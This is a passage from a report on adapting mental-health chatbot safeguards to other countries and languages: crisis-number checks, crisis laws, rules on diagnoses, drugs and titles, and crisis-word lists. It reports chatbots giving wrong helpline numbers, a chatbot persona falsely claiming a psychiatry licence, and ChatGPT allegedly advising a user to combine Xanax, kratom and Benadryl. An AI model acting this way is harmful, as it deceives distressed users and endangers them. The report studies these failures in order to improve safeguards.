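For a user in Poland, the check wrongly keeps a reply with an American number and rejects one with a Polish number. The test of the layer could not have revealed these errors because neither set of conversations came from a particular country. The clinicians had deliberately restricted the list to the United States.

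The matching method needs to change along with the list of crisis numbers. The matcher of Lyu and colleagues accepts only standalone three-digit numbers, so it would reject 1564 even if someone added it to the list. In an Arabic reply, the number may also appear as ١٥٦٤, which a matcher can miss just as it can miss a dose in Nepali digits. The Polish helpline number, 116 123, is usually written with a space, so such a matcher would treat it as two three-digit numbers. The first of these, 116, also begins the children's helpline number, 116 111. A Polish matcher would have to remove spaces and hyphens from telephone numbers before comparing them with the list, and someone would have to check that it does so correctly.

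Even in America the list is narrow. The check does not accept the Crisis Text Line (text 741741), a helpline's name, or a link to a helpline's website. Two of the five models that wrote the replies, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, never used 988 or 911 in the sample, and the layer blocked at least three-quarters of their replies. The check can also be too lenient. It passes "I know 988 didn't help you last time" because the sentence contains the number.

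Lyu and colleagues have not tried their layer in another country or language. They say that adapting it would require:

- a local list of crisis resources, with a matcher that the developers have rewritten and tested for it;
- local clinicians to revise the checks and the referral wording, with the solver checking each revision;
- translated questions for the model, tested as a new prompt against local clinicians' labels;
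- new decisions about which signals trigger the checks and how to treat uncertainty, based on measured costs.

Someone could finish the list of crisis numbers in an afternoon. The rest of the work, such as wording the referral, needs clinicians. "Talk to a licensed therapist" is easy to translate, but people in a district with no therapist can't follow that advice. Local clinicians would know whether a family doctor or a community health worker is the realistic first contact.

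### How chatbots choose a helpline

Chatbots often gave wrong crisis numbers in a study published in 2025 by Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University. They tested 29 chatbots, of which 24 were mental health apps and five were general assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers sent each one increasingly serious messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk, beginning with "I feel very depressed" and ending with a user about to take an overdose.

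Researchers rated 15 of the chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Twenty-three suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* adds that the numbers were mostly American, and that only just over half of the apps gave the right one after the researchers told them the location. Companies have changed their products since then, so these counts may not describe today's chatbots. But they show that checking a reply for a crisis number isn't enough, because a rule that accepted any country's helpline would have passed all 18 of those first answers.

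Giving someone a wrong crisis number may be worse than giving them none. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that sending a person to a helpline that has closed or never existed can deepen their distress and reduce their trust. Someone who has just managed to ask for help may not try a second number if the first is not in service.

Errors of this kind are likely when a model writes the number from memory. When Futurism posed as a suicidal customer to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in November 2025, Rufus often recommended a helpline but frequently gave the wrong number. The number can also be out of date. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT gave an old American helpline number instead of 988 in tests by the research organization RAND.

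The largest companies no longer rely entirely on the chatbot to supply the number. On Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude, Anthropic runs a small second model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, the site displays a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains an international directory. The helplines shown depend on the user's location. According to Anthropic's published protocol, Americans see 988 and the Crisis Text Line, and users elsewhere get a link to services in their region. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar system that also uses ThroughLine and the user's location. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries and daily maintenance of the list. These are the company's claims about its own product, but a list that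 people maintain is surely a better source of telephone numbers than a language model's memory.

Under this arrangement, a lexical rule needs a list for each country instead of two fixed numbers. It passes a reply if the user sees at least one entry from the list for their current country. The rule has to search the banner as well as the reply, or it will raise a false alarm whenever the number appears only in the banner. If the program doesn't know the country, it can ask the user, or show an international directory until it knows.

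A chatbot can't reliably infer a user's country from the language of the conversation. The US and Canada both use 988, so a French speaker in Montreal needs the same number as an English speaker in Chicago, and a different one from a French speaker in Paris. If a developer translates the rule into French and replaces 988 with France's helpline, French speakers in Montreal will get the wrong number, even though the English version had the right one.

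A helpline that matches the user's location may not have staff who speak their language. Find A Helpline, ThroughLine's public directory, has separate settings for language and country. Someone in the United States can switch the menus to Japanese, but the descriptions of the American helplines stay in English, and the person who answers the phone may not speak Japanese. A check based only on location would accept such a number, even though it does very little for a caller who can't understand the person answering. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues say that replies should fit both the user's location and their language. A rule about crisis numbers therefore requires a record of which languages each helpline's staff speak, and preferably at what hours.

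Many mental health apps from smaller developers send users' messages to a large company's model through a programming interface (API), which does not include a banner shown on the company's own website. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared APIs with consumer products by putting 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each by each route. The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered riskiest 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time through the consumer product.

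The study measured how direct the answers were, not whether they included a helpline, and a direct answer can be a good one. When the question was what to do about suicidal thoughts, advice to call 988 counted as direct. The API tests also ran without the instructions that a developer would normally add. Still, the study's warning that safety in the consumer product may not carry over applies especially to a helpline banner, which is not part of the model. The developer of a Polish app built on an American model has to supply the list of Polish helplines and the code that displays it.

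### What the law requires

Some laws now require crisis referrals. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the duties in California, Washington and Oregon. These laws cover companion chatbots, systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over time. California's and Washington's definitions are broad enough that they may include general assistants. Oregon's is narrower and exempts software that supports patient care in a facility, so a mental health chatbot could fall under one state's law and outside another's. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) summarizes China's rules for services that offer continuing emotional interaction.

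| Law | In force from | What must happen when a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | A notice refers the user to crisis services, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line |
| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | The provider intervenes and promptly contacts the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | The chatbot refers the user to the 988 lifeline, with contact details and a link; for users under 25 it may give a youth line instead |
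| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | A response refers the user to appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line |

Oregon's duty comes closest to a lexical rule, because a regulator or a user's lawyer can check much of it by searching the reply for 988 and a link. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts the damages at $1,000 per violation. Naming the number in the law is reasonable because the law protects users in Oregon, where 988 works. A developer who copied Oregon's wording into a worldwide rule would repeat the Polish mistake.

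None of the three American provisions specifies a language. If someone in Portland writes in Vietnamese and gets an English notice with the 988 number and a link, the notice contains everything on Oregon's list, even if the user can't read it. Washington's word "appropriate" gives a court more room to find such a notice inadequate. California's reporting duty won't expose the problem, because the annual reports that companies must file from July 2027 count all the crisis referrals they issued, including those users couldn't read.

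Under the Chinese measures, if a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a life is in danger, the provider must contact a particular person, such as a guardian, whose details it collects in the service agreement. Someone adapting the American rule for China might replace 988 with a Chinese hotline and translate the rest perfectly, but the service would still break the law if nobody contacted that person. Searching the chatbot's reply cannot show whether anyone did. Unlike giving a hotline number, contacting a relative can put users at risk. Some are in danger because of their families, and others may hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that will report them to a parent.

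These duties depend on where a company offers its service, not on the language its users write in. The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers abroad. From January, a companion chatbot that talks in Mandarin to a student in Portland will have to refer the student to 988. One that has the same conversation in Shanghai has to contact the student's guardian or emergency contact.

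## Rules about diagnoses, symptoms, medicines and professional titles

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, a company whose users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns a character named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired all the time. According to the complaint, Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that judging whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, Emilie claimed to have one and gave an invalid number.

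Common rules on clinical terms forbid a chatbot from diagnosing the user, using a disorder's name for ordinary sadness, giving a dose for a medicine it names, or presenting itself as a licensed professional. An English phrase matcher can partly enforce each rule with entries such as "you have depression", "sertraline" near a number and "mg", or "I'm a psychologist". An entry is easy to translate if the other language has one matching term, but it may have several or none.

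### Official names and everyday words

Developers can often look up the formal names of disorders instead of translating them. Psychiatrists rely on two manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR. Both have authorized translations, which give the Spanish for "generalized anxiety disorder", for example, as *trastorno de ansiedad generalizada*. ICD-11 also gives each disorder a code that is the same in every language. But many languages, including Shona, have no official version of either manual. Official names also change over time. Japanese psychiatrists renamed schizophrenia in 2002, so a Japanese list needs both the old and new names.

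Chatbots talking to the public are more likely to write "depression" or "anxiety", which are everyday words as well as clinical ones, and everyday words for feelings cover different ranges of meaning in different languages. German *Angst* means both anxiety and fear. If a developer bans it as a translation of "anxiety", the matcher will flag *Keine Angst* (literally "no fear"), which Germans use to say "don't worry". English "depressed" can describe an illness or a passing low mood, whereas Japanese has *utsubyō* for the illness and *ochikonde iru* for feeling down. A rule against calling ordinary sadness a disorder may therefore work better in Japanese than in English.

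Rules against diagnosing also depend on grammar. They should block "you have depression" but allow "many people have depression", so an English pattern might look for "you have" before the name of a disorder. Spanish has at least three singular equivalents: the informal *tienes*, the formal *tiene*, and *tenés* in Argentina. A list written in Madrid could easily omit *tenés*. Including *tiene* causes false alarms, because *tiene depresión* can also mean "she has depression", as in a reply about the user's mother.

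A matcher can't detect whether someone's sadness is ordinary, so a developer can only approximate that rule, for example by letting the chatbot use the word "depression" only after the user has. In Spanish, a football fan whose team has lost might write *estoy depre*, slang for feeling low. If the developer lists *depre* as a form of *depresión*, the chatbot may talk to this fan about depression. If not, the chatbot will avoid the subject with a user who is ill and describes it with the same slang.

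### Idioms of distress

People also describe suffering in ways that match no official diagnosis. The anthropologist Mark Nichter called these idioms of distress. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) explains that the DSM-5 groups them under a broader heading, cultural concepts of distress. The heading covers syndromes (symptoms that occur together), idioms (ways of talking about distress) and explanations (beliefs about its cause), and one term can be all three.

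*Ataque de nervios*, "attack of nerves", is a Spanish term that people from the Caribbean and other parts of Latin America use for a sudden loss of control, often after bad news or a family conflict. The person may scream, cry, tremble, feel heat rising from the chest to the head, lash out or faint. Some of this resembles a panic attack, but a panic attack can come without any cause and is mainly fear, while an *ataque* may be mostly grief or rage. If a rule lists the phrase as a synonym for "anxiety", the chatbot might send a breathing exercise to someone who has just learned of a death. The rule would also treat the *ataque* as a disorder, even though relatives at a funeral may consider it fitting. But some people harm themselves during an *ataque*, so developers can't ignore the phrase.

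Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", both for a symptom and for what they believe caused it. *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa* credits Patel, Simunyu and Gwanzura with one of the first academic descriptions, and cites a count of more than 130 studies of similar expressions around the world. The idiom overlaps with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, among others. If a rule maps it to "depression", the chatbot will miss the user's explanation. For example, someone who says they are ill from thinking too much about a debt has named the debt as the problem. The literal English translation understates the distress, because "I think too much" sounds to an American like a mild complaint about one's personality.

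The Chinese term *shenjing shuairuo*, "weakness of the nervous system", was a routine diagnosis for decades. It covers exhaustion, poor sleep, headaches, irritability and trouble concentrating, often linked to pressure at work or a sense of failure. Western doctors once used the same diagnosis, neurasthenia, which ICD-10 included but ICD-11 no longer lists as a separate disorder. A developer who builds a Chinese list from ICD-11 would therefore leave out a diagnosis that many older Chinese people know, and the chatbot could tell a user "you have *shenjing shuairuo*" without breaking the rule. Mapping the term to "depression" would close that gap, but some people accept the older term because it describes a tired body and doesn't suggest mental illness, so for them "depression" would be a new and more serious diagnosis.

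If a developer checks an English translation of the conversation instead, *ataque de nervios* may be translated as "panic attack". The matcher will then find a diagnosis in a Spanish reply that only repeated the user's phrase.

Varieties of English also have idioms of distress. Cork and colleagues reviewed a study conducted in English in southeast Liberia whose title includes the local expression "My heart die in me". Two other studies in their review concern "tension", an English word that people in India use for a kind of distress. An American list might include "tension" without covering what an Indian user means by it.

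### What happened when researchers put idioms into questionnaires

Cork and colleagues found 29 papers that had built idioms of distress into a mental health questionnaire or a treatment. Only two concerned treatments, and five adapted a questionnaire from elsewhere. Most of the others described new questionnaires for the people whose idioms the researchers had collected, usually through interviews and focus groups. The papers used up to 19 different terms for idioms of distress, which makes this research hard to search for.

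Most of the questionnaires performed well on the usual statistical tests, but the exceptions matter for anyone sorting idioms into "anxiety" and "depression". A depression scale built partly from local expressions, tested on patients with depression or anxiety, had a specificity of 64%, so it wrongly flagged about 36 in 100 of those without depression. A Haitian depression questionnaire also raised too many false alarms, and its developers could not reduce them without missing an unacceptable number of people who were ill. Developers of word lists face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

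The translation work looked weaker. Cork and colleagues rated 17 papers on eight points, such as whether translators worked independently and whether a committee reviewed the result. Only a study from Afghanistan described all eight adequately. The top rating for forward and backward translation required several translations in each direction, and no paper earned it. Only two papers clearly reported that their translators had worked independently.

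These ratings depend partly on how fully researchers reported their work, so a journal's word limit can lower the rating of a careful study. Some of the papers also translated the idioms only to publish in English, and a poor English gloss does not harm a questionnaire that Sri Lankans complete in Sinhala. But papers of this kind had the worst ratings, and an English-speaking developer searching for idioms to put on a list would find their glosses.

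### Is one list of diagnoses enough?

A shared list of diagnoses, with an official translation for each language, would be easy to make and audit, but whether it would be adequate depends partly on an old dispute in psychiatry.

Those who favour universal diagnoses argue that people everywhere can have the core symptoms of depression, whatever they call them, and that a common vocabulary lets a doctor in Lima use research from Seoul. Some of their best evidence comes from a critic of this view, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman. In 1982 he reported on 100 patients in Hunan whom Chinese doctors had diagnosed with neurasthenia, and found that 87 of them had major depression by American criteria.

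Kleinman warned against what he called the category fallacy, which is to take a diagnosis developed in one culture, find people in another who fit its criteria, and assume that it means the same thing there. He did not conclude that the Chinese doctors had simply missed depression. In 1985 the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere illustrated the problem by imagining a South Asian diagnosis applied to Americans. Many South Asians recognize an illness caused by loss of semen, with signs such as weight loss, sexual fantasies and discoloured urine. A researcher could define the criteria precisely and find Americans who meet them, but few psychiatrists would accept that those Americans had the illness, even if the questionnaire had passed every back-translation.

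Cork and colleagues see a risk of this fallacy in a Sri Lankan study. The study kept the idioms that correlated with depression and concluded that only certain idioms help to detect disorders "such as depression". The other idioms might indicate a local condition that the study did not test for. The review also cites the cultural psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer and Leslie Swartz, who argue that some idioms cannot be translated, however careful the procedure. It points out that the DSM-5's glossary of cultural concepts contains no English terms, although "nervous breakdown" could arguably be one.

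The critics are right that symptom counts alone can't establish that two illnesses are the same. But a chatbot that tells someone in Harare "you have major depression" has made a diagnosis whether or not the category suits Zimbabwe, and if it doesn't, the rule against diagnosing is needed even more. A shared list of diagnoses is therefore a sensible minimum for the rule on the chatbot's own vocabulary, with local diagnoses such as *shenjing shuairuo* added.

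A rule that responds to the user's words, however, needs a separate action for *kufungisisa*, since a person who writes it may never mention a diagnosis. The chatbot could ask what the person keeps thinking about and whether they are sleeping, and the developer wouldn't have to decide which disorder the word means. The developer would need to establish that *kufungisisa* and depression are conceptually equivalent only if the chatbot sent everyone who used the word down the English path for depression.

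### Medicines and doses

Generic names of medicines are easier to translate than diagnoses, because they refer to a molecule. The World Health Organization assigns international names to active ingredients, and these names often look alike across languages. The stem "sertralin" matches English "sertraline", Spanish *sertralina* and German *Sertralin*. Some names differ even within a language. Americans say "acetaminophen" and the British say "paracetamol", while Spanish uses *acetaminofén* in Colombia and *paracetamol* in Spain.

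Brand names depend on the country, as crisis numbers do.

| Active ingredient | A brand in the United States | A brand in Spain | A brand in Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | Zoloft | Besitran | Altruline |
| Alprazolam | Xanax | Trankimazin | Tafil |

A Spanish list needs both Mexican and American brand names, since a Mexican user in Los Angeles may know a medicine by either. A list that pairs brands with ingredients also needs to record the country, because the same brand can contain different medicines in different countries. Benadryl in American pharmacies usually contains diphenhydramine, which makes people drowsy. In Britain, the tablets and capsules contain other antihistamines that are less sedating.

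The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that on the day of Nelson's overdose ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom and suggested that he could add Benadryl. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT no longer available. A rule that flags a medicine's name near a number and "mg" would miss advice to combine substances if the advice gave no amounts. A list drawn from a register of approved medicines would also lack kratom, a plant product that Malaysians call *ketum*.

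Doses are also written in different ways. Spaniards write half a milligram as "0,5 mg", with a comma. A pattern written for decimal points would match only "5 mg", and a rule that deleted the match would leave a stray "0," in the reply. In Brazil and Mexico, patients can take clonazepam, a sedative, as drops, so a reply could recommend "ten drops" without mentioning milligrams. "Half a tablet" contains no digits. Lyu and colleagues use a language model for their medication check, which can recognize these as doses, but a developer would still have to test how reliably it does so in each language.

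### Professional titles in California law

California has made the rule about professional titles law. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) on October 11, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) attributes the bill to concern about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists, and lists no opponents. A later bill, SB 903, would have gone further by banning the advertising of chatbots as therapy, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). The governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

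AB 489 extends California's existing laws on health-care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the restricted terms in its advertising or operation. It also bans any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction. The Nelson family's lawsuit includes a claim under a California provision that fits this description.

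The older laws contain word lists. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2902* treats people as claiming to be psychologists if their title or description of services includes "psychology", "psychological", "psychotherapist" or one of several related terms. For physicians, *California § 2054* lists "doctor", "physician", "Dr.", "M.D." and "D.O." A program can search for these terms. AB 489 also bans implying that a human is answering, which requires interpretation, so it is only partly a lexical rule. The two parts can give different results. "I'm an AI psychologist" contains a listed word but doesn't imply that a human is replying, while "I've treated hundreds of patients like you" implies it without using a title.

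AB 489 doesn't mention languages or limit "term, letter, or phrase" to English, so a chatbot that says *soy psicóloga* ("I'm a psychologist") most likely breaks the law. Even if *psicóloga* doesn't count as a term listed in section 2902, the section also covers anyone who claims to be trained or expert in psychology, in whatever words. The physicians' list ends with "any other terms or letters" that suggest the person is a doctor. These open-ended clauses let the law cover claims made in Spanish. A matcher has no such clause, and translating its entries one by one soon produces errors.

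| English entry | Obvious Spanish entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| licensed | *licenciada* | Usually means that a woman has a university degree; misses *colegiada* (Spain) and *con cédula profesional* (Mexico), which indicate that someone may practise |
| Dr. | *Dr.* | Misses the feminine *Dra.* |
| psychological | *psicológico* | Flags *apoyo psicológico*, "psychological support", even in a referral to a human |

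Even in English, a chatbot that must tell distressed users to see a licensed therapist can't also have "licensed therapist" on its list of banned wording. The developer has to ban the title only where the chatbot applies it to itself, with patterns such as "I'm a" or "as a" before the profession. Spanish drops both the pronoun and the article, so the first pattern becomes *soy* followed by a title in either gender. The second becomes *como* followed by a title. But *como psicóloga* can mean "as a psychologist" or "like a psychologist", so the filter would wrongly flag a reply in which the chatbot says it can't examine anyone *como psicóloga*.

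California's rules for lawyers already address this kind of mistranslation. An American notary public mainly witnesses signatures, but in much of Latin America a *notario público* is a highly qualified lawyer. Immigrants who see *notario* on an office door may trust someone with no legal training. *CA Bus & Prof Code § 6126.7* (2024) prohibits people who are not attorneys from literally translating titles that imply they are, and gives *notario* as an example. It defines a literal translation as one made "without regard to the true meaning" in the other language. The penalty can reach $1,000 a day. Under the *California Code, Government Code*, a notary who uses *notario* also loses their commission for at least a year.

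AB 489 has no such clause. If a company translates "licensed in psychology" as *licenciada en psicología*, a Mexican reader will understand that the chatbot has a psychology degree, and may well take it for a human psychologist. If the company keeps the phrase and argues that it refers only to a degree, the licensing board will have to show what Spanish speakers in California take it to imply, and comprehension interviews would be better evidence than a dictionary.

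## Lists of crisis words in users' messages

Developers can control a chatbot's vocabulary but not its users'. A list of trigger words therefore has to detect messages from people in danger even when those messages contain typos, slang or emojis, or mix two languages.

### From a message to a match

A program with a trigger list usually cleans the text, splits it into words, reduces inflected words to a base form, looks for entries from the list, and checks whether a negation cancels the match. Given "I'm TIRED of living!!", it changes the capitals to lowercase, removes the punctuation, splits the text into words, and reduces "tired" to "tire" and "living" to "live". It has reduced the list entry "tired of living" in the same way, so the message matches the entry. No "not" or "never" comes before the phrase, so the match triggers the rule.

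Each step can break in another language. Cleaning is supposed to make different spellings of a word identical. In Turkish, the capital of "i" is "İ", with a dot. Software with English settings adds nearly invisible extra dots when it lowercases "İNTİHAR" ("suicide"), so the word doesn't match the entry *intihar*. Arabic speakers often leave out the small marks on letters, so "I want to die" can appear as أريد أن أموت or اريد ان اموت. People read these as the same sentence, but all three words differ to a computer.

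Splitting text into words is harder in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. *Creating a Chinese suicide dictionary for identifying suicide risk on social media* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives 想死 ("want to die") as a typical entry. The comedian Feng Gong has often greeted viewers of China's New Year television gala with 我想死你们啦 ("I've missed you all to death"), which contains the same two characters. Here 想 means "miss", and 死 ("die") only adds emphasis. A substring search for 想死 flags the greeting. A program that splits the greeting into words correctly doesn't flag it, but such programs make mistakes, especially with slang.

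English words mostly change at the end, so a stem like "suicid*" matches both "suicide" and "suicidal". Arabic words also change in the middle: *amūt* is "I die", *māt* is "he died" and *mayyit* is "dead". No single stem covers all of these, so the developer needs a grammar program or a list of every form. Short stems can also match unrelated words. The Korean verb "to die" has the stem 죽, which is also the word for rice porridge, a common food for people who are ill.

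With exact matching, an entry of several words matches only one word order. *Ich will nicht mehr leben* is German for "I don't want to live any more", but after *weil* ("because"), the verb *will* ("want") moves to the end, as in *weil ich nicht mehr leben will*.

Negation causes the most trouble. A typical program for English ignores a match if "not" or "don't" comes shortly before it. Turkish puts the negation inside the verb, so *ölmek istiyorum* means "I want to die" and *ölmek istemiyorum* means "I don't want to die". A program that reduces verbs to their base form before checking for negation deletes this difference. In Chinese, 不想死 ("don't want to die") contains 想死 ("want to die"), so a search for the second phrase also matches the first.

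Even in English, a negation doesn't always mean the writer is safe. The 50 English phrases that Schoene and colleagues translated include "can't go on", "never wake up" and "dont want to be here", where the negation expresses the danger. Someone who writes "I don't want to die, I just want this to stop" may also need help. Exempting a few negated phrases that native speakers consider harmless is probably safer than cancelling every match near a "not".

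A match also doesn't show when something happened or to whom. In *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labelled 600 Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and several kinds of abuse. Of their 484 crisis labels, 209 (43%) concerned the past, and they did not label descriptions of other people's crises. English verb tenses help a matcher somewhat, since "I wanted to die" differs from "I want to die". Chinese verbs have no tense and speakers often omit "I", so 想死 ("want to die") may refer to last year or to a friend, depending on the sentences around it.

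### What a translated list misses

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Suicidal-Oriented Word Embedding toward Suicide Prevention*, collected 10,000 posts from a Korean online forum about suicide. One post reads, in their translation, "I hope my eyes don't open when I lie down to sleep." It contains no word for death or suicide. The English list has "never wake up" and "sleep forever", which express the same wish, but translating those phrases into Korean is unlikely to produce a sentence about eyes opening. Another post describes only a bodily feeling of something pressing down from above.

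Religious phrases are easy to miss too. Schoene and colleagues asked native speakers what the English list lacked, and someone suggested the Danish *forenes med gud*, "unite with the Lord". A developer can add this phrase, but believers may also use it when talking about a grandmother's funeral.

Some users disguise their words, often because social media platforms delete posts about suicide. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), 8.6% of the simulated crisis messages included slang or disguised language, such as "unalive" for "kill". Chinese users sometimes write 紫砂, the purple clay used for traditional teapots, because it sounds almost like 自杀 ("suicide"). Translating "unalive" will not produce 紫砂, and a list that includes 紫砂 will also flag messages about teapots.

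### Exaggeration and false alarms

People who are not in crisis often talk about dying. Spanish speakers write *me muero de risa* ("I'm dying of laughter"). Koreans add 죽겠다 (roughly "I could die") to complaints about hunger, tiredness or the heat, and to remarks about how cute a puppy is. Parents in Lebanon and Syria call a child *to'borni* ("may you bury me"), which expresses the hope that the child will outlive them.

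English has such phrases too, and whoever wrote the English list may have tested it against them. As with *aventura*, a translator can correctly translate "I'm dying" as *me muero* without noticing the other sentences in which the Spanish phrase occurs.

A developer can reduce these false alarms with a second list, of harmless phrases that the program removes before it looks for triggers. The program should remove only the phrase, because skipping the whole message would mean ignoring a user who writes, in Spanish, "I'm dying of laughter, nobody would miss me anyway."

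### Why a few more false alarms matter so much

Most messages to a chatbot don't come from someone in crisis, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If *p* is the share of messages that express a crisis, *s* the share of those that the program catches, and *f* the share of ordinary messages that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are right is

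*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Verily, tested the company's crisis filter on 900 crisis messages and 900 ordinary ones. It caught 99% of the crisis messages and flagged 0.8% of the ordinary ones, so 99% of its flags were right. The researchers calculated that if only 2% of messages expressed a crisis, 72% of its flags would be right. The filter uses a language model, but the same calculation applies to word lists.

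Suppose a translated list still catches 99% of crisis messages but also flags 4% of ordinary ones, because the translators overlooked a few exaggerations. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages if 2% of them involve a crisis, and if 0.2% do.

| Crisis messages | Ordinary messages flagged | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 1,980 | 784 | 72% |
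| 2,000 | 4% | 1,980 | 3,920 | 34% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 198 | 798 | 20% |
| 200 | 4% | 198 | 3,992 | 5% |

The problem would barely show in a test set that is half crisis messages, where the same change lowers the share of correct flags only from 99% to 96%. Real filters can wrongly flag far more than 4% of ordinary messages. A general-purpose guard model from Nvidia flagged 24% of them in the same test, and if 2% of messages were crisis messages, only 6% of its flags would be right.

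How much false alarms matter depends on what a flag does. If it shows a helpline banner, twenty unnecessary banners for each necessary one may be tolerable. If it sends the message to a human reviewer, the reviewer will soon stop reading carefully, and Nelson and colleagues warn of this kind of alert fatigue. A false alarm can also endanger the user in countries where attempting suicide is a crime. Schoene and colleagues cite a 2016 count of 25 such countries. Several have since changed their laws, but in the others a stored record that wrongly labels someone as suicidal could still cause trouble for that person.

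### Translating, expanding or collecting

The easiest way to build a list is to translate an English one. Schoene and colleagues asked native speakers of five languages how much of the meaning machine translations of their 50 phrases kept, from 1 (none) to 4 (all), and whether people use each translated phrase when they talk about suicidal thoughts.

| Language | Average rating for meaning | Phrases that people use about suicidal thoughts |
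|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3.74 | about 43 of 50 |
| Catalan | 3.68 | about 40 of 50 |
| Galician | 3.48 | about 48 of 50 |
| German | 3.12 | about 37 of 50 |
| Finnish | 2.80 | about 24 of 50 |

The Danish translations kept the most meaning, but the Galician ones were more often phrases that people use. About half the Finnish list would be useless. Some languages had only two raters, and none of the raters had clinical training, so small differences between languages mean little. As with translated questionnaires, this kind of comparison also can't show which phrases are missing from a list, so a list could score 50 out of 50 and still miss most people in danger.

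Translating a list also preserves its faults. The English list includes "last day", "time to go" and the puzzling "hit life". A message about the last day of school matches the English list, and the same message in Galician will match a good translation of it.

Another method is to start with known words and use a program to find similar ones. Lv and colleagues did this for Chinese, after making the first list by hand. Eight postgraduates picked out words that suggested risk from two general dictionaries of emotional words and from posts on the Chinese platform Weibo by 31 users who had died by suicide and 1,000 ordinary users. Three other researchers then cut the list from 7,908 words to 1,862 by removing words whose meaning depends on context. "Unfair", for instance, can express the writer's own despair or sympathy for someone else.

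The team then used word2vec, a program that treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, to find the four closest words to each entry. This produced up to 7,448 suggestions, presumably with some duplicates, and the researchers kept 306. Automatic expansion can find slang that nobody thought of, but native speakers have to discard most of the suggestions. The same is probably true of phrases generated by an LLM.

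Lee and colleagues built a Korean list without experts. They collected another 10,000 posts, most of them from two counselling forums, and a program extracted the 1,000 most typical words. These include "want to die" and "depression", but also "father", "grade" and "dream". The researchers also compared the 100 most typical words of suicide-related posts in Korean, English and Chinese. Only 27 words were on all three lists, and 44 were only on the Korean one, many of them about school, work or looks. These words give some idea of what troubles young Koreans, but a chatbot can't start the crisis procedure every time a student mentions a grade.

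Lv and colleagues handle such weak signals by giving each word one, two or three points. A post counts as risky if its words total at least three points, so one three-point word is enough, but weaker words have to occur together. Anyone who translates such a list has to reset the points, because a phrase that is alarming in one language may be a common exaggeration in another.

The Chinese list did better than a general one. Lv and colleagues gave 788 Weibo users a questionnaire on suicide risk and trained a statistical model to identify the high scorers from a month of posts. Of the people the model flagged, 60% were high scorers when it counted words from the suicide list, compared with 43% when it used the Chinese version of LIWC, the word-counting program. Both versions found only 40% of the high scorers. In *Using Linguistic Features to Estimate Suicide Probability of Chinese Microblog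 Users*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) also improved on the Chinese LIWC by adding topics that a program had found in the users' posts.

In a smaller test with 60 users, the list's results correlated with expert ratings at 0.507 for one week of posts but only 0.063 for three months. Lv and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to new slang missing from the list, but this is doubtful because the longer period only added older posts. Whatever the cause, a list that works on one sample of text may fail on another in the same language.

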